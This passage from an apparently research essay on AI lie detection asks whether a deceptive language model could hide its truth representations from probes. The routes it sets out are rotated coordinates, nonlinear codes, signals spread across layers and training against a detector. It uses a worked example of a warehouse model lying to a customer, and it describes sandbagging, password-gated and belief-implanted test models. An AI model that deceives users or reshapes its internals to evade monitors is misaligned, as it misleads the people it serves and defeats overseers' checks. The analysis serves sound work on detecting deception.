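The state therefore holds at least as much information about truth as the answers do. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, rely on the same fact when they treat shared information as necessary for a model to use a concept.

The model's accuracy sets a minimum for the left-hand side. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be the correct answer to a question, the uncertainty before seeing the model's answer is 1 bit. If the model is right 90% of the time, seeing its answer leaves at most *H*(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits of uncertainty, where *H* is the binary entropy function used earlier to calculate the value of knowing whether a text is reliable. The state must therefore hold at least 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the truth.

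| Accuracy on balanced yes-or-no questions | Least information in the state (bits) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.92 |

A model that gives the wrong answer 90% of the time has the same minimum as one that gives the right answer 90% of the time, because anyone could reverse its answers.

The inequality applies to the whole "state", meaning everything that the later computation can read at every token position, so the one activation that a detector reads may hold none of the information. The inequality also doesn't limit how hard the information is to read. Anyone with an atlas can tell from the words "The city of Chicago is in Canada" that the statement is false, so activations that only record the words hold the full bit of information about its truth before the model has compared them with anything it knows. At the other extreme, Belrose and colleagues point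 out that activations could encode a concept cryptographically, in which case nobody could feasibly decode it.

### The same computation in rotated coordinates

A model's behaviour doesn't determine which direction in its activations stands for truth. Suppose that true statements are at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). The later layers read the direction *r* = (1, 0), and so does the detector. Now rotate every activation by 90 degrees, and rotate *r* with them. True statements move to (0, 1), false ones to (0, −1), and *r* becomes (0, 1). Rotations preserve dot products, so for any rotation *R*,

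(*Rr*)·(*Ra*) = *r·a*

and the later layers get exactly the numbers they got before. The detector, which nobody has rotated, now scores every statement 0.

| Rotation | Later layers read (true / false) | Old probe (true / false) | Refitted probe (true / false) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 / −1 | 1 / −1 | 1 / −1 |
| 90 degrees | 1 / −1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / −1 |
| 180 degrees | 1 / −1 | −1 / 1 | 1 / −1 |

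*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out that two networks can carry out the same computation in different internal coordinates. For example, rotating a model's internal coordinates and adjusting its weights to match leaves its output unchanged on every input but makes the old probe useless. So the claim that hiding truth representations always degrades reasoning is false if it covers every possible set of weights and the detector stays fixed.

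Training might not produce such a model. All the layers of a transformer share one residual stream, so an exact rotation of the stream would need matching changes in every part that reads from it or writes to it. If the activations rotated by 60 degrees and the parts that read them stayed fixed, the value they read would fall by half. If both rotated together, performance would be the same at every angle. We can't tell from the mathematics which case is closer to what training does.

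Ordinary models already change the directions of their representations from one layer to the next. In *Representations in Motion* (2026), the representations start to rotate at around layer 9, where runs in which the model lies also begin to diverge from honest runs. A classifier using each run's projections onto three directions, across layers, distinguished three kinds of run with 90% accuracy, where chance is 33%. Later layers can evidently use representations whose directions change with depth, but a probe fitted at one layer may fail at another.

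### A truth code that has no direction

Refitting a linear probe undoes any rotation. It doesn't help with the following arrangement, in which truth has no direction at all:

| Activation | Statement | Product of the two entries | Score under *w* = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | True | 1 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | True | 1 | −2 |
| (1, −1) | False | −1 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | False | −1 | 0 |

The true statements average (0, 0) and so do the false ones, so the difference-in-means method returns a vector of zeros. Other linear probes rank the statements no better than chance. With weights (*w*₁, *w*₂), the true statements score ±(*w*₁ + *w*₂) and the false ones ±(*w*₁ − *w*₂). If the true scores lie further from zero, one is higher than both false scores and the other is lower than both. If the false scores lie further from zero, each true score is higher than exactly one of them. Either way, the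 true statement scores higher in two of the four true-false pairs, and counting ties as half gives the same total. The AUROC is therefore always 0.5, even though the product of the two entries separates true from false perfectly.

A linear probe can still partly separate these points. With *w* = (1, 1) and a hand-picked threshold of 1, it classifies three of the four correctly, but it labels half of the true statements false.

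Activations are linearly guarded when no linear probe can predict the property with lower loss than a constant guess. Belrose and colleagues prove that, in general, this holds if and only if every class has the same mean activation. The proof that equal means are enough uses Jensen's inequality. For a convex loss, a probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss on that class's mean activation. If all classes have the same mean, the probe therefore can't do better than always guessing its output at that mean. Conversely, if the means differ, some linear probe does better than a constant guess.

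The theorem covers convex losses such as cross-entropy, which logistic regression minimises. The number of errors isn't a convex loss, so the threshold that gets three of four right doesn't contradict the theorem. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that scores can still rank true statements above false ones better than chance when the two means are equal. For example, if three true statements score 1, 1 and −2 and three false ones all score 0, both means are 0 but the AUROC is 2/3.

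The theorem is partly reassuring for lie detection. Every linear probe on a layer of LLaMA3-8B would fail only if the average activations of true and false statements matched in all 4,096 entries. Any mismatch gives a refitted probe some signal, although a small one may be too weak to be useful.

### Could the model itself read such a code?

Part of this four-point structure exists in real models. Let the first entry be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one, and let the second be the statement's position along Bürger and colleagues' polarity-sensitive direction. A true affirmative statement is at (1, 1), a true negated one at (−1, −1), a false affirmative one at (1, −1) and a false negated one at (−1, 1). A model that kept only these two features would still represent the truth perfectly, but no linear probe could beat a constant guess on an equal mix of affirmative and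 negated statements. Linear probes work on the models that Bürger and colleagues studied because those models also have a general truth direction.

Something similar may happen when models reason in writing. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) finds that the signal for whether a line of reasoning leads to a correct answer is entangled with the type of reasoning, such as making a plan or recalling a fact. It suggests that the signal is "likely piecewise linear", with a different linear pattern for each type, so using a single probe for all types is suboptimal.

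Later layers could read a product easily. In the four models that Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) study in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, each feed-forward neuron takes two linear readings of the activation, passes one through a fixed curve and multiplies the results. Three of the models use the curve SiLU(*x*) = *x*/(1 + e^−*x*), for which

SiLU(*x*)·*y* − SiLU(−*x*)·*y* = *xy*

Two such neurons therefore compute the product of the entries exactly.

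Even a linear classifier can recover the truth if it chooses among more than two options. It can score each of the four points by taking the dot product of the activation with that point. The right point scores 2, its neighbours 0 and the opposite point −2, so the highest score identifies the point, and the point determines whether the statement is true. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows more generally that linear classifiers with several classes can completely recover a concept that no linear probe could predict directly. A model's output step also makes a linear choice among many tokens, so a code that defeats a linear true-or-false probe isn't necessarily hard for the model to use.

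### Do ordinary models hold truth in several places?

A model wouldn't need to invent a new code if it already held the truth in places the detector doesn't read. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, looked for such places in Llama-3.3-70B. They collected five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, logical claims, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgements. They also collected sycophantic lies, in which the model dropped its own answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In another dataset, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement violated the user's expectations.

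Probes trained on any of the five kinds worked well on the others, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on the sycophantic and pretend-dishonest data. A probe trained on all the data did well on all of it, so there is a direction that covers every case, but a probe trained on too narrow a set of statements doesn't find it.

The researchers then repeatedly trained a probe on all the data and removed the direction it found, as Elazar and colleagues had done with BERT. They found five directions, at right angles to one another, that each separated honest from dishonest examples in every domain. The first correctly classified 85% of the examples involving logical claims and all of those in a test where a model lies about insider trading. After removing these five and nine more that only some domains shared, the researchers still found four directions for each domain that worked well in that domain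 but barely better than chance in the others.

The count of directions is misleading, although together with Yu and colleagues' five-dimensional cones it suggests that a model has plenty of spare truth directions. Each round removes only the direction that one probe used, which can leave part of the same signal behind, as ablating the logistic-regression direction did with the four invented statements about sentence length. When Belrose and colleagues used this repeated method to remove part-of-speech information from BERT, 20 rounds deleted 360 dimensions and still left some of the information readable. Their own method, LEACE, removed all the linear information by deleting only 17 dimensions. For a true-or-false label, LEACE needs to delete only one dimension per layer, so five accurate directions at right angles could all reflect one signal.

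A second experiment avoids this problem, so it is better evidence of separate signals. Ying and colleagues used LEACE to erase everything a linear probe could read about one kind of truth. The accuracy of probes for that kind fell to chance, but new probes trained on the other kinds still worked perfectly on their own domains. The retrained probes also transferred to some domains and failed completely on others, so the kinds of truth share some directions but not all. A detector trained only on definitions, for example, could lose its signal while facts about the world stayed readable.

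None of this shows that the model would use the remaining signals. To test whether the directions affect the model's answers, Ying and colleagues steered an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,024 factual questions and measured the ratio of the probability of the right answer to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Steering along directions specific to one domain raised the log of this ratio by 0.05 on average, which is about a 5% increase in the ratio. Steering along the general direction lowered the log by 0.07. The researchers suggest that a general direction may be a mixture that a probe can detect but that plays no part in producing truthful answers. If so, the detectors with the broadest coverage rely on something that a model could rearrange with little harm to its answers. However, the effects are small, and the general direction may have done badly because it also included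 features related to sycophancy, which don't help with factual questions.

Ordinary post-training also changes where the signals are. Before post-training, probes trained on plain statements detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. After post-training, this fell to 0.59 and 0.62. Ying and colleagues found the same change in two Qwen models, but only when they constrained the probes more strongly. Post-training can therefore move the signal for one kind of lie away from what a truth probe detects, even when no detector is used in training. This is in tension with FAR.AI's claim that models have difficulty learning entirely new representations in post-training, although rearranging old features is presumably easier than learning new ones.

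### What happens when researchers remove part of the signal?

If a model kept a backup of its truth representation, ablating one part of the model might bring the backup into use. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) saw something that looks similar in *The Hydra Effect*. They ablated one attention layer at a time in a seven-billion-parameter model while it completed factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer and made up for part of the loss. They could not tell whether the later layer also replaced the features that the ablated layer would have passed on.

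Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect when they ablated single attention heads on ordinary text. They measured repair as the difference between a head's direct contribution to the right token's score and the actual drop in that score after ablation. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the score but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation, because ablating a head tends to shorten the activation and normalisation then magnifies what remains.

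Ahmad and colleagues studied self-repair in true-or-false verdicts, which makes their results more relevant to lie detection. They asked four models whether simple statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the correct verdict. To measure this, the researchers patched in the neurons' values from a matching statement with the opposite truth value, so that they now supported the wrong verdict. The table shows how strongly each model favoured the right verdict over the wrong one, adding together the results for a true statement and a false one:

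| Model | Normally | With the main neurons reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.78 | 3.67 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.50 | 4.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.76 | 8.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 11.59 | 5.03 |

All four models still favoured the right verdict on average, by 43% to 47% of the usual margin. Yet a detector that read only these neurons would have been exactly wrong, so premise 5 looks weak for this task. However, the neurons may carry the answer more than the truth, since Llama's main neuron directly promotes the words "true" and "yes" and suppresses "false". The study also covers just one question format and one token position.

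The same study argues that most apparent self-repair occurs because removing a signal also removes the opposition to it. Suppose that the main neurons contribute 4 towards the right verdict, another neuron that always opposes them contributes −1, and the rest of the model contributes 3, for a total of 6. If researchers remove the main neurons' signal, the opposing neuron has nothing to oppose and contributes 0. The total falls to 3, a loss of 3 instead of the expected 4. The smaller loss looks like repair, but the opposing neuron has supplied no information about the truth.

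Ahmad and colleagues found this pattern in 52 of the 81 later components they tested. As the researchers weakened the main signal, these components' contributions changed roughly in a straight line, which is what constant opposition would produce. A backup that switched on only after the signal failed would produce a jump. Self-repair of this kind is therefore not evidence that a model rebuilds a lost truth representation, although the 3 units that came from elsewhere all along are evidence of redundancy.

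### Are truth features among the nonlinear ones?

Language models represent some things in ways that linear probes decode poorly, as the title of *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) suggests. *More than Correlation* (2023) tried to recover the locations of places from the activations of two older models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, and found that small neural networks consistently did better than linear probes. In the Othello experiment, published as *Emergent World Representations* (2022), small neural networks also recovered the board accurately, while linear probes did poorly. These small networks hardly beat linear probes when the model's weights were random, so they were decoding something the model had learned.

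In 2023, however, Neel Nanda reported that the Othello model's record of the board is linear after all. A linear probe works if it is trained to identify the pieces of the player about to move, instead of black pieces. Whether a piece is black depends on both whose turn it is and whether the piece belongs to that player, which is the same four-point arrangement. The nonlinear feature was made of two linear ones, and the researchers had first probed for the wrong variable. Similarly, a truth signal that seems to have disappeared could still be present, with a direction that depends on a variable nobody has thought to include.

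The evidence so far suggests that models represent truth linearly. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compared four types of probe on true and false statements in several models, and two linear types, including logistic regression, were the most accurate. Small neural networks did worse. They can imitate any linear probe, so their lower accuracy must come from how they learned. The result suggests there was little nonlinear information left to find, but nobody had trained these models to hide anything.

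### Truth in the changes between layers

A detector that reads one layer can also miss a signal spread over several. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, built a classifier that ignores the activations themselves and reads how they change from each layer to the next:

*d*(*ℓ*) = *h*(*ℓ* + 1) − *h*(*ℓ*)

where *h*(*ℓ*) is the activation at layer *ℓ*. A small recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, takes in these changes for every layer and token and judges whether an answer is correct.

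They trained the classifier on one set of questions at a time and tested it on eight others. With Llama-3.1-8B, it beat a linear probe on the middle layer on average for all eight training sets. These are the results after training on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions:

| What the classifier reads | Average accuracy on the other datasets (%) |
|---|---|
| Middle layer, linear probe | 70.5 |
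| Middle layer, recurrent network | 70.4 |
| Last token, all layers | 73.7 |
| All changes, ignoring their order | 73.2 |
| All changes, in order | 79.3 |
| Activations at all layers, in order | 83.6 |

The recurrent network had no advantage when it read only the middle layer, so the gain comes from using several layers, not from the network's flexibility. The changes weren't essential here, since the raw activations in the last row did even better. But with a different training set, the raw activations averaged 69.9% and the changes 76.8%.

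The classifier's advantage over the linear probe falls from 8.8 percentage points to 4.2 without BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The classifier trained on ARC-Challenge scored 96.9% on BoolQ, although one trained on BoolQ itself scored only 85.1%. Damirchi and colleagues don't explain this. The classifier also detects wrong answers rather than lies.

Each change is the difference between two activations, so the changes contain no information that the activations lack, and the experiment isn't evidence of a hidden store of truth. It suggests that a model could weaken the signal at the layer a detector reads while leaving it spread over other layers, and that a detector reading many layers would have a better chance of finding it.

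### The model's own readers must adapt too

Defenders of the load-bearing argument have a good reply to all these possibilities. Changing the form of a model's truth representation affects the model's own later layers as well as the detector. Those layers learned to use the old form, and unless they learn to use the new one, the model will lose access to the information.

Belrose and colleagues show how badly a model can do without that adjustment. They erased the information that a linear probe could read about parts of speech from the input to every layer, and measured how well each model then predicted text. The loss is in bits per byte, and lower is better:

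| Model | Normally | Random directions erased | Parts of speech erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 |

After linear information about parts of speech was erased, Pythia 12B did worse than a predictor that uses only token frequencies, which would have a loss of 2.66. Any nonlinear trace of that information that survived was clearly not enough to prevent this. The models depended on the linear form and had no ready substitute.

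That supports premise 5, with two reservations. Truth matters to fewer words than grammar does, so erasing it in the same way could do much less harm. The models also were not retrained, and Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a model trained under such a constraint would encode the concept nonlinearly instead.

Another reason to think a nonlinear code would be hard to keep hidden is that the model must decode it at some point to act on the truth. In the four-point example, a neuron that multiplies the two entries produces exactly the linear signal that the code was hiding. If the neuron writes its result to the residual stream, a linear probe at a later layer can read it. To avoid this, the model would have to turn the product directly into a decision. The warehouse model from earlier, for instance, could go straight from the hidden code to "reorder the part". A probe for truth would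 then find nothing, though a probe for the decision might reveal that the model was reordering a part it had just said was in stock.

### Refitting the detector

Developers can also adapt their probes. A linear probe works again after any rotation once it is refitted, and a nonlinear probe can read the four-point code. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that if every kind of probe they try fails, that is strong evidence, though not proof, that the information isn't there. The evidence is much weaker if training has penalised what those probes can read.

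More flexible probes raise the concern behind Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, that a probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model's representations. A large enough detector could learn to recognise the words of a statement and check them against its own knowledge, like the judges in EleutherAI's experiments that read only the text. It would then detect falsehoods without reading the model's beliefs, and it would fail on the facts that the model knows and the detector doesn't.

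The result of refitting a detector also depends on how its training statements are labelled. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), Dies, Maynard and colleagues trained linear probes on 16 open models to separate true statements from everything else, then changed which statements counted as "not true". The probes' boundaries moved most when the relabelled statements were about things the models had probably never encountered, such as invented words. Developers who refit a detector to a new version of a model therefore need to choose its training statements carefully, or they may mistake a change in labelling for a change in the model.

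If a model has changed how it represents truth everywhere, developers can find the new direction using a few hundred uncontroversial facts. If the change applies only while the model is lying, those facts will lead them to the old direction, which is still intact. To find the direction the model uses while lying, they need labeled examples of its own lies, which are harder to get because developers must first catch the lies in some other way.

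## Does lying require the model to keep track of the truth?

A model's need for its truth representations protects a lie detector only if the model needs them while it is lying. A model can use its knowledge to answer honestly and still produce some falsehoods without using it. Training could then remove the truth signal from those falsehoods alone, without necessarily reducing the model's abilities.

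### Reflexive and strategic lies

FAR.AI's *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* accepts that some lies need no stored truth, such as a reflexive "No" that a model could learn to give whenever someone asks whether it is misaligned. It argues that strategic deception is different, because a model that lies only when it won't be caught, or gives plausible excuses for suspicious behaviour, has to keep its story consistent across many situations. The paper says this "likely requires" strong representations of both the truth the model is concealing and the fact that it is being deceptive.

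One of the team's test models shows how hard it is to tell the two kinds of lie apart. The model always uses the word "incidentally" when it answers physics questions, and it denies having this goal unless the questioner gives a password. Because it can reveal the goal, the team considers it reasonable to say that the model "knows" about it. But a model could follow the rule "deny it unless you see the password" without checking whether it has the goal.

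*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) draws a similar distinction between conditioned and complex deception. An opossum that plays dead by instinct when it feels threatened is an example of conditioned deception. Bluffing in poker is complex deception, because the player does it for its effect on what the opponent believes. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum.

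To tell whether a behaviour is deliberate deception or a learned habit, researchers have to change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes too. A dog might whine at the door as if it needs the toilet, then play in the garden once it is let out. If it keeps whining at an owner who clearly doesn't believe it, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door.

Models can be just as hard to classify. Smith and colleagues discuss one that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, because the task was narrow. If they are right, the model could evade a detector without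 losing its ability to reason, since the deception didn't depend on reasoning about the truth.

### One false word and ten follow-up questions

The warehouse model from earlier shows how much of the truth a model must know to tell each kind of lie. Suppose the warehouse sold its last unit of a part on Monday and expects more on the 20th. A customer asks whether the part is in stock, and the model says "Yes." If it says this about every part, it never has to check the records. By the earlier inequality for how much a model must know, always answering "yes" requires 0 bits of information about the stock.

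Now suppose the customer asks ten more questions, and the model wants to make the sale without the customer discovering the lie:

| Follow-up question | What a safe reply depends on | Must the model know that the shelf is empty? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. How many do you have? | Any plausible number | No |
| 2. What does the part weigh? | The catalogue | No |
| 3. Which shelf is it on? | A plausible invention | No |
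| 4. How many did you say you had? | The first reply | No |
| 5. Why does your website say it's sold out? | An excuse about the website | No |
| 6. Can I collect it this afternoon? | An obstacle to collection | Yes |
| 7. Will that be sorted out tomorrow? | The obstacle and the delivery date | Yes |
| 8. Can you send me a photo of it? | A reason not to | Yes |
| 9. When would it reach me by post? | A date after the 20th | Yes |
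| 10. Are you sure you have it? | The story so far | No |

The model can give six of the ten replies using only the false story, the catalogue and the conversation so far. Even someone who believed the part was in stock would blame the website in reply to question 5. The model needs the truth to answer the other four questions because acting on the false story would expose the lie. Like the person who claims to have an invisible dragon, the model has to anticipate which tests its story would fail.

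The model may not need to consult the stock record four times, though. After question 6, it could form a plan such as "prevent any inspection until the 20th" and follow it from then on. The plan depends on the truth, but a probe trained on true and false statements might not detect it.

A model needs the truth when it has to behave differently depending on what is true, however long the conversation is. A model that stalled every customer could get through all ten questions without checking the stock, although it would lose sales of parts it had. Even a one-word "Yes" requires the truth if the model lies only about parts that will arrive before the customer notices. To flatter a user, a model has to predict what the user wants to hear, but it doesn't have to work out whether that is true.

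### Does a strategic lie have to leave a readable signal?

Even if a lie depends on the truth, a detector may not find a consistent sign of lying. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is just a huge table of stored replies, which it looks up using scrambled codes. Some replies might look like strategic lies, but nothing in the codes would distinguish them from honest ones, so a detector trained on some of the lies could not find the others. No real model could be a complete table, because storing a reply to every possible conversation would take far too much memory.

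Their more realistic example is a chess program that searches through possible moves. It may often play the same tactic even though no part of it represents that tactic, because it finds each move through a separate search. A model could similarly deceive in a regular way without a feature for deception. The authors don't find this exact mechanism very plausible for language models, but they suggest that models that reason in activations instead of words might have something in common with it.

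These examples cast more doubt on the deception feature than on the truth representation, both of which FAR.AI expects a strategic liar to have. To answer questions 6 to 9 safely for thousands of different parts, the warehouse model needs information about the stock in some form, but it doesn't obviously need a separate record that it is being deceptive.

Smith and colleagues also describe an easy case for detection, in which some feature is active whenever the model lies. They point out that such a feature could help cause the lie or be a "side product" of it. A detector could use the feature either way, but a side product is an unused feature like those discussed earlier, so the load-bearing argument gives no reason to expect that hiding it would degrade the model's reasoning.

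### When the context changes the belief

A model may also believe its false answer. Smith and colleagues used a system prompt to tell Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. In ordinary conversation, they found it very hard to get Gemini to stop claiming to be Qwen, so they think the prompt changed its belief about its identity. Gemini seems less likely to have been simply obeying the prompt, because telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect.

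Gemini behaved differently on MASK, an honesty test that includes fictional scenarios. In one, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether a secure facility has been breached. When the researchers told the model it could stop roleplaying, it almost always went back to describing itself as a Google model. The two cases look similar in a dataset of "lies", but the model probably kept its real belief only on MASK.

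If the context has changed what the model believes, there may be no concealed truth for a detector to find. A model might therefore evade detection without much damage to its reasoning, through the temporary "strategic delusion" that Evans and colleagues described. For example, few tasks depend on which company made a model, so a false belief about that would do little harm.

### Where is the truth during a false answer?

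In an early test, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 12 tasks each (*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, 2023). The resulting models answered correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and made systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". The researchers then trained linear probes on prompts that mentioned Alice and tested them on prompts that mentioned Bob.

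Each probe's score was the share of the gap it closed between two reference probes. The lower reference learned Bob's answers and the upper one learned the correct answers from Alice's prompts. The best method closed 89% of the gap. In a harder test, the probes learned only from Alice's easy questions and were tested on Bob's hard ones. The references then had AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.87, and the best method reached 0.79, closing about three quarters of the gap.

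This shows that the truth often stays readable while a model answers falsely. Whether the false answer *needs* the truth depends on the rule behind Bob's errors. The table gives the results of the best method for four tasks in the harder test:

| Task | What determines Bob's answer | Does the rule need the correct answer? | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sum | Whether the result is the correct sum with its first digit raised by one | Yes | 81 |
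| Decide whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | Whether the second sentence contains a negation word | No | 86 |
| Judge the sentiment of a review | Whether it contains a word from a list of positive words | No | 92 |
| Say whether a city is in the northern hemisphere | Whether its longitude is above zero | No | 92 |

The probes recovered at least as much of the truth in the last three tasks, where Bob's rule doesn't depend on it, as in the first. The models probably kept computing the correct answer because they needed it for Alice, whose prompts differ from Bob's only in the name. Training could therefore remove the truth signal on Bob's prompts without making his answers in those three tasks less accurate by his rule. It might harm Alice's answers, but only if the change spread to her prompts.

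These models may not be lying, either. Some of the prompts ask whether *Bob thinks* that a city is in the northern hemisphere, so an answer that is wrong about the city could correctly describe what Bob thinks. Smith and colleagues raise the related possibility that training a model to answer wrongly after a trigger teaches it that the trigger changes which answer is right.

Direct instructions to lie avoid this ambiguity about whose opinion the model is giving. Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to lie about the capital of Australia. They converted the activations at each layer into the word the model would predict if it stopped at that layer. At the question mark, the late layers confidently predicted "Canberra", the correct answer. The predictions changed to wrong answers such as "Sydney" at the next few tokens, which are fixed formatting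 that marks the start of the model's reply. The model finally answered "Melbourne".

The researchers then switched off parts of the model to see which ones produced the lie, averaging the results over 200 examples:

1. At the formatting tokens, attention brings in the subject of the question around layer 10 and the instruction to lie around layers 11 and 12.
2. The feed-forward parts of layers 1 to 15 help to form the lie at these tokens. Switching them off often made the model tell the truth.
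3. The last token before the reply reads the result around layer 13.

When the model answered truthfully, the formatting tokens mattered much less. The lie also depended on few components. Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced its wrong answers to about the rate it had when not asked to lie. The researchers had chosen questions that the model normally answered correctly and almost always answered wrongly when told to lie. They found a similar pattern in a Qwen model, in somewhat later layers.

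Since disabling the lie restored the correct answer, the model could still retrieve that answer while the instruction to lie was present. It probably also uses the truth to choose a falsehood, because it has to avoid the correct answer. Always naming the largest city would give a false capital for Australia but the true one for France. Huan and colleagues didn't directly test whether the model uses the truth this way. One test would be to remove "Canberra" from the activations and see whether the model then sometimes named it by accident.

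Even a positive result would not show that the model judges statements as true or false, because knowing a fact is different from judging a statement. The answer "Canberra" appeared at the question mark, not the judgment that a truth probe is meant to detect, which is that "Melbourne is the capital of Australia" is false.

### Do the test models believe what they deny?

Researchers often test detectors on models they have trained to hide something, such as a secret goal. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of such open models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. The creators of three families had checked only the models' behaviour. Another family underperforms unless the prompt contains a password. Its creators wrote that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", meaning that the models probably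 don't think of themselves as underperforming on purpose.

A better check, similar to Herrmann and Levinstein's use criterion, is whether the hidden belief affects tasks that never mention it. Cooney and colleagues tested models that deny knowing the user's gender by asking them to translate sentences into French, where the user's gender determines some word endings. If a model chooses feminine endings for "I was very pleased", it is using the belief that it denies. An earlier model trained to assume that the user was female still assumed the user was male 23% of the time on such tasks. The researchers' own models made the intended assumption in 60% of cases with one base model and 78% with another. Perfect scores weren't possible because some tasks had good answers that assumed no gender.

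Verifying beliefs in this way is circular. To label a statement a lie, researchers must show that the model believes otherwise, which already requires some way of detecting the lie. Test sets will therefore tend to leave out the lies that are hardest to detect. If a detector misses a supposed lie and nobody has verified the model's belief, the model may have concealed the truth, or it may have had no belief that contradicted its statement.

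The training itself seems to cause some of the drop in performance on trained lies. The probe that reads the reply to "did you lie?" had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when a prompt told the model to conceal the user's gender, well above its median of 0.65 on the models trained to conceal something. That training used no detector. Perhaps it made the denials habitual, so that the model relied less on its representation of the truth when giving them, but the experiment can't confirm this.

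### The detector may read the wrong place

A model that needs the truth to lie may not need it at the tokens and layers the detector reads. For example, when asked directly about the user's gender, one of Cooney and colleagues' models wrote in its private reasoning that it knew the user was female and should deny knowing. It then wrote the denial. The truth was relevant while the model decided what to do, but to write the reply it needed only its decision to deny knowing.

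Neither of the study's two probes scores the reasoning. The probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions averages its score over the visible reply, and the "did you lie?" probe reads only the yes-or-no answer to that later question. Training could therefore change the activations that either probe reads without changing how the model uses the truth in its reasoning. The change might spread to the reasoning, since the same weights process every token. But the formatting tokens in *Can LLMs Lie?* show that a model can do very different work at neighbouring positions.

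The choice of layer can cause the same problem. In Llama, the components that create the lie act mostly by layer 15, but Huan and colleagues found the strongest signal of lying in layers 15 to 30. A developer who picks the layer with the clearest signal may read the finished lie instead of the truth used to produce it.

Mallen and colleagues found that probes trained on Alice's prompts worked well on Bob's in the middle layers, but in later layers their outputs sometimes matched Bob's false answers. The last layer still represented the truth, since a new probe trained on the correct answers to Bob's prompts recovered it there with an AUROC of 0.862, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. The old probe had learned a direction that tracked the correct answer in Alice's context but the model's upcoming answer in Bob's.

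To reduce this risk, they chose the earliest layer that kept at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance. If the best layer has an AUROC of 0.90, for example, they would accept the first layer that reaches 0.88. This avoids late layers that only reflect the output, but it doesn't show that the model uses the truth at the chosen layer.

Averaging over a long conversation can also hide a signal that appears in only a few places. Suppose the warehouse model's activations give a suspicion score of 10 in the four replies that need the truth and 0 in the other six. If the replies are equally long, the average is 4, which may be too low to trigger an alarm. Using the highest score instead would catch the lie, but one misleading token could then flag an honest conversation.

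## What happened to ability when training changed a model's truth representations?

If the load-bearing argument is right, a model will lose ability when training changes its truth representations to evade a detector. Experiments on two related kinds of training give some evidence about this. In the first, researchers train a model to believe something false, so its truth representations should change too. In the second, a lie detector helps decide which replies earn a reward, so the model can either become honest or learn to lie undetected.

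### How researchers implant a false belief

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught 24 false claims to Llama-3.3-70B, one at a time. Their main method was synthetic document fine-tuning:

1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including its causes and consequences.
2. A language model wrote about 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages.
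3. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained the model to predict the text of both.

They compared this with two quicker methods: using a persuasive system prompt and editing the weights that link a subject to a fact.

The researchers tested the depth of a model's belief in three ways. To see how widely the model applied the belief, they gave it tasks that depended on the false claim but didn't mention it. For example, a model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should use the higher temperature when it writes code for a smart oven. To see how firmly the model held the belief, they told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, or had another model argue against the claim. Finally, they used a truth probe trained on unrelated statements to check whether the model represented the false claim as true and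 the fact it replaced as false.

Prompts spread the claim to related tasks, but the models often abandoned it under challenge. Editing the weights worked poorly on every test. Training on documents worked best, with results that depended on how plausible the claim was:

| Kind of claim | Example | Did the belief survive challenges? | Could a stricter probe still identify it as false? |
|---|---|---|---|
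| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in 2025 | Usually | No |
| Event covered by the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Mostly |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Mostly |

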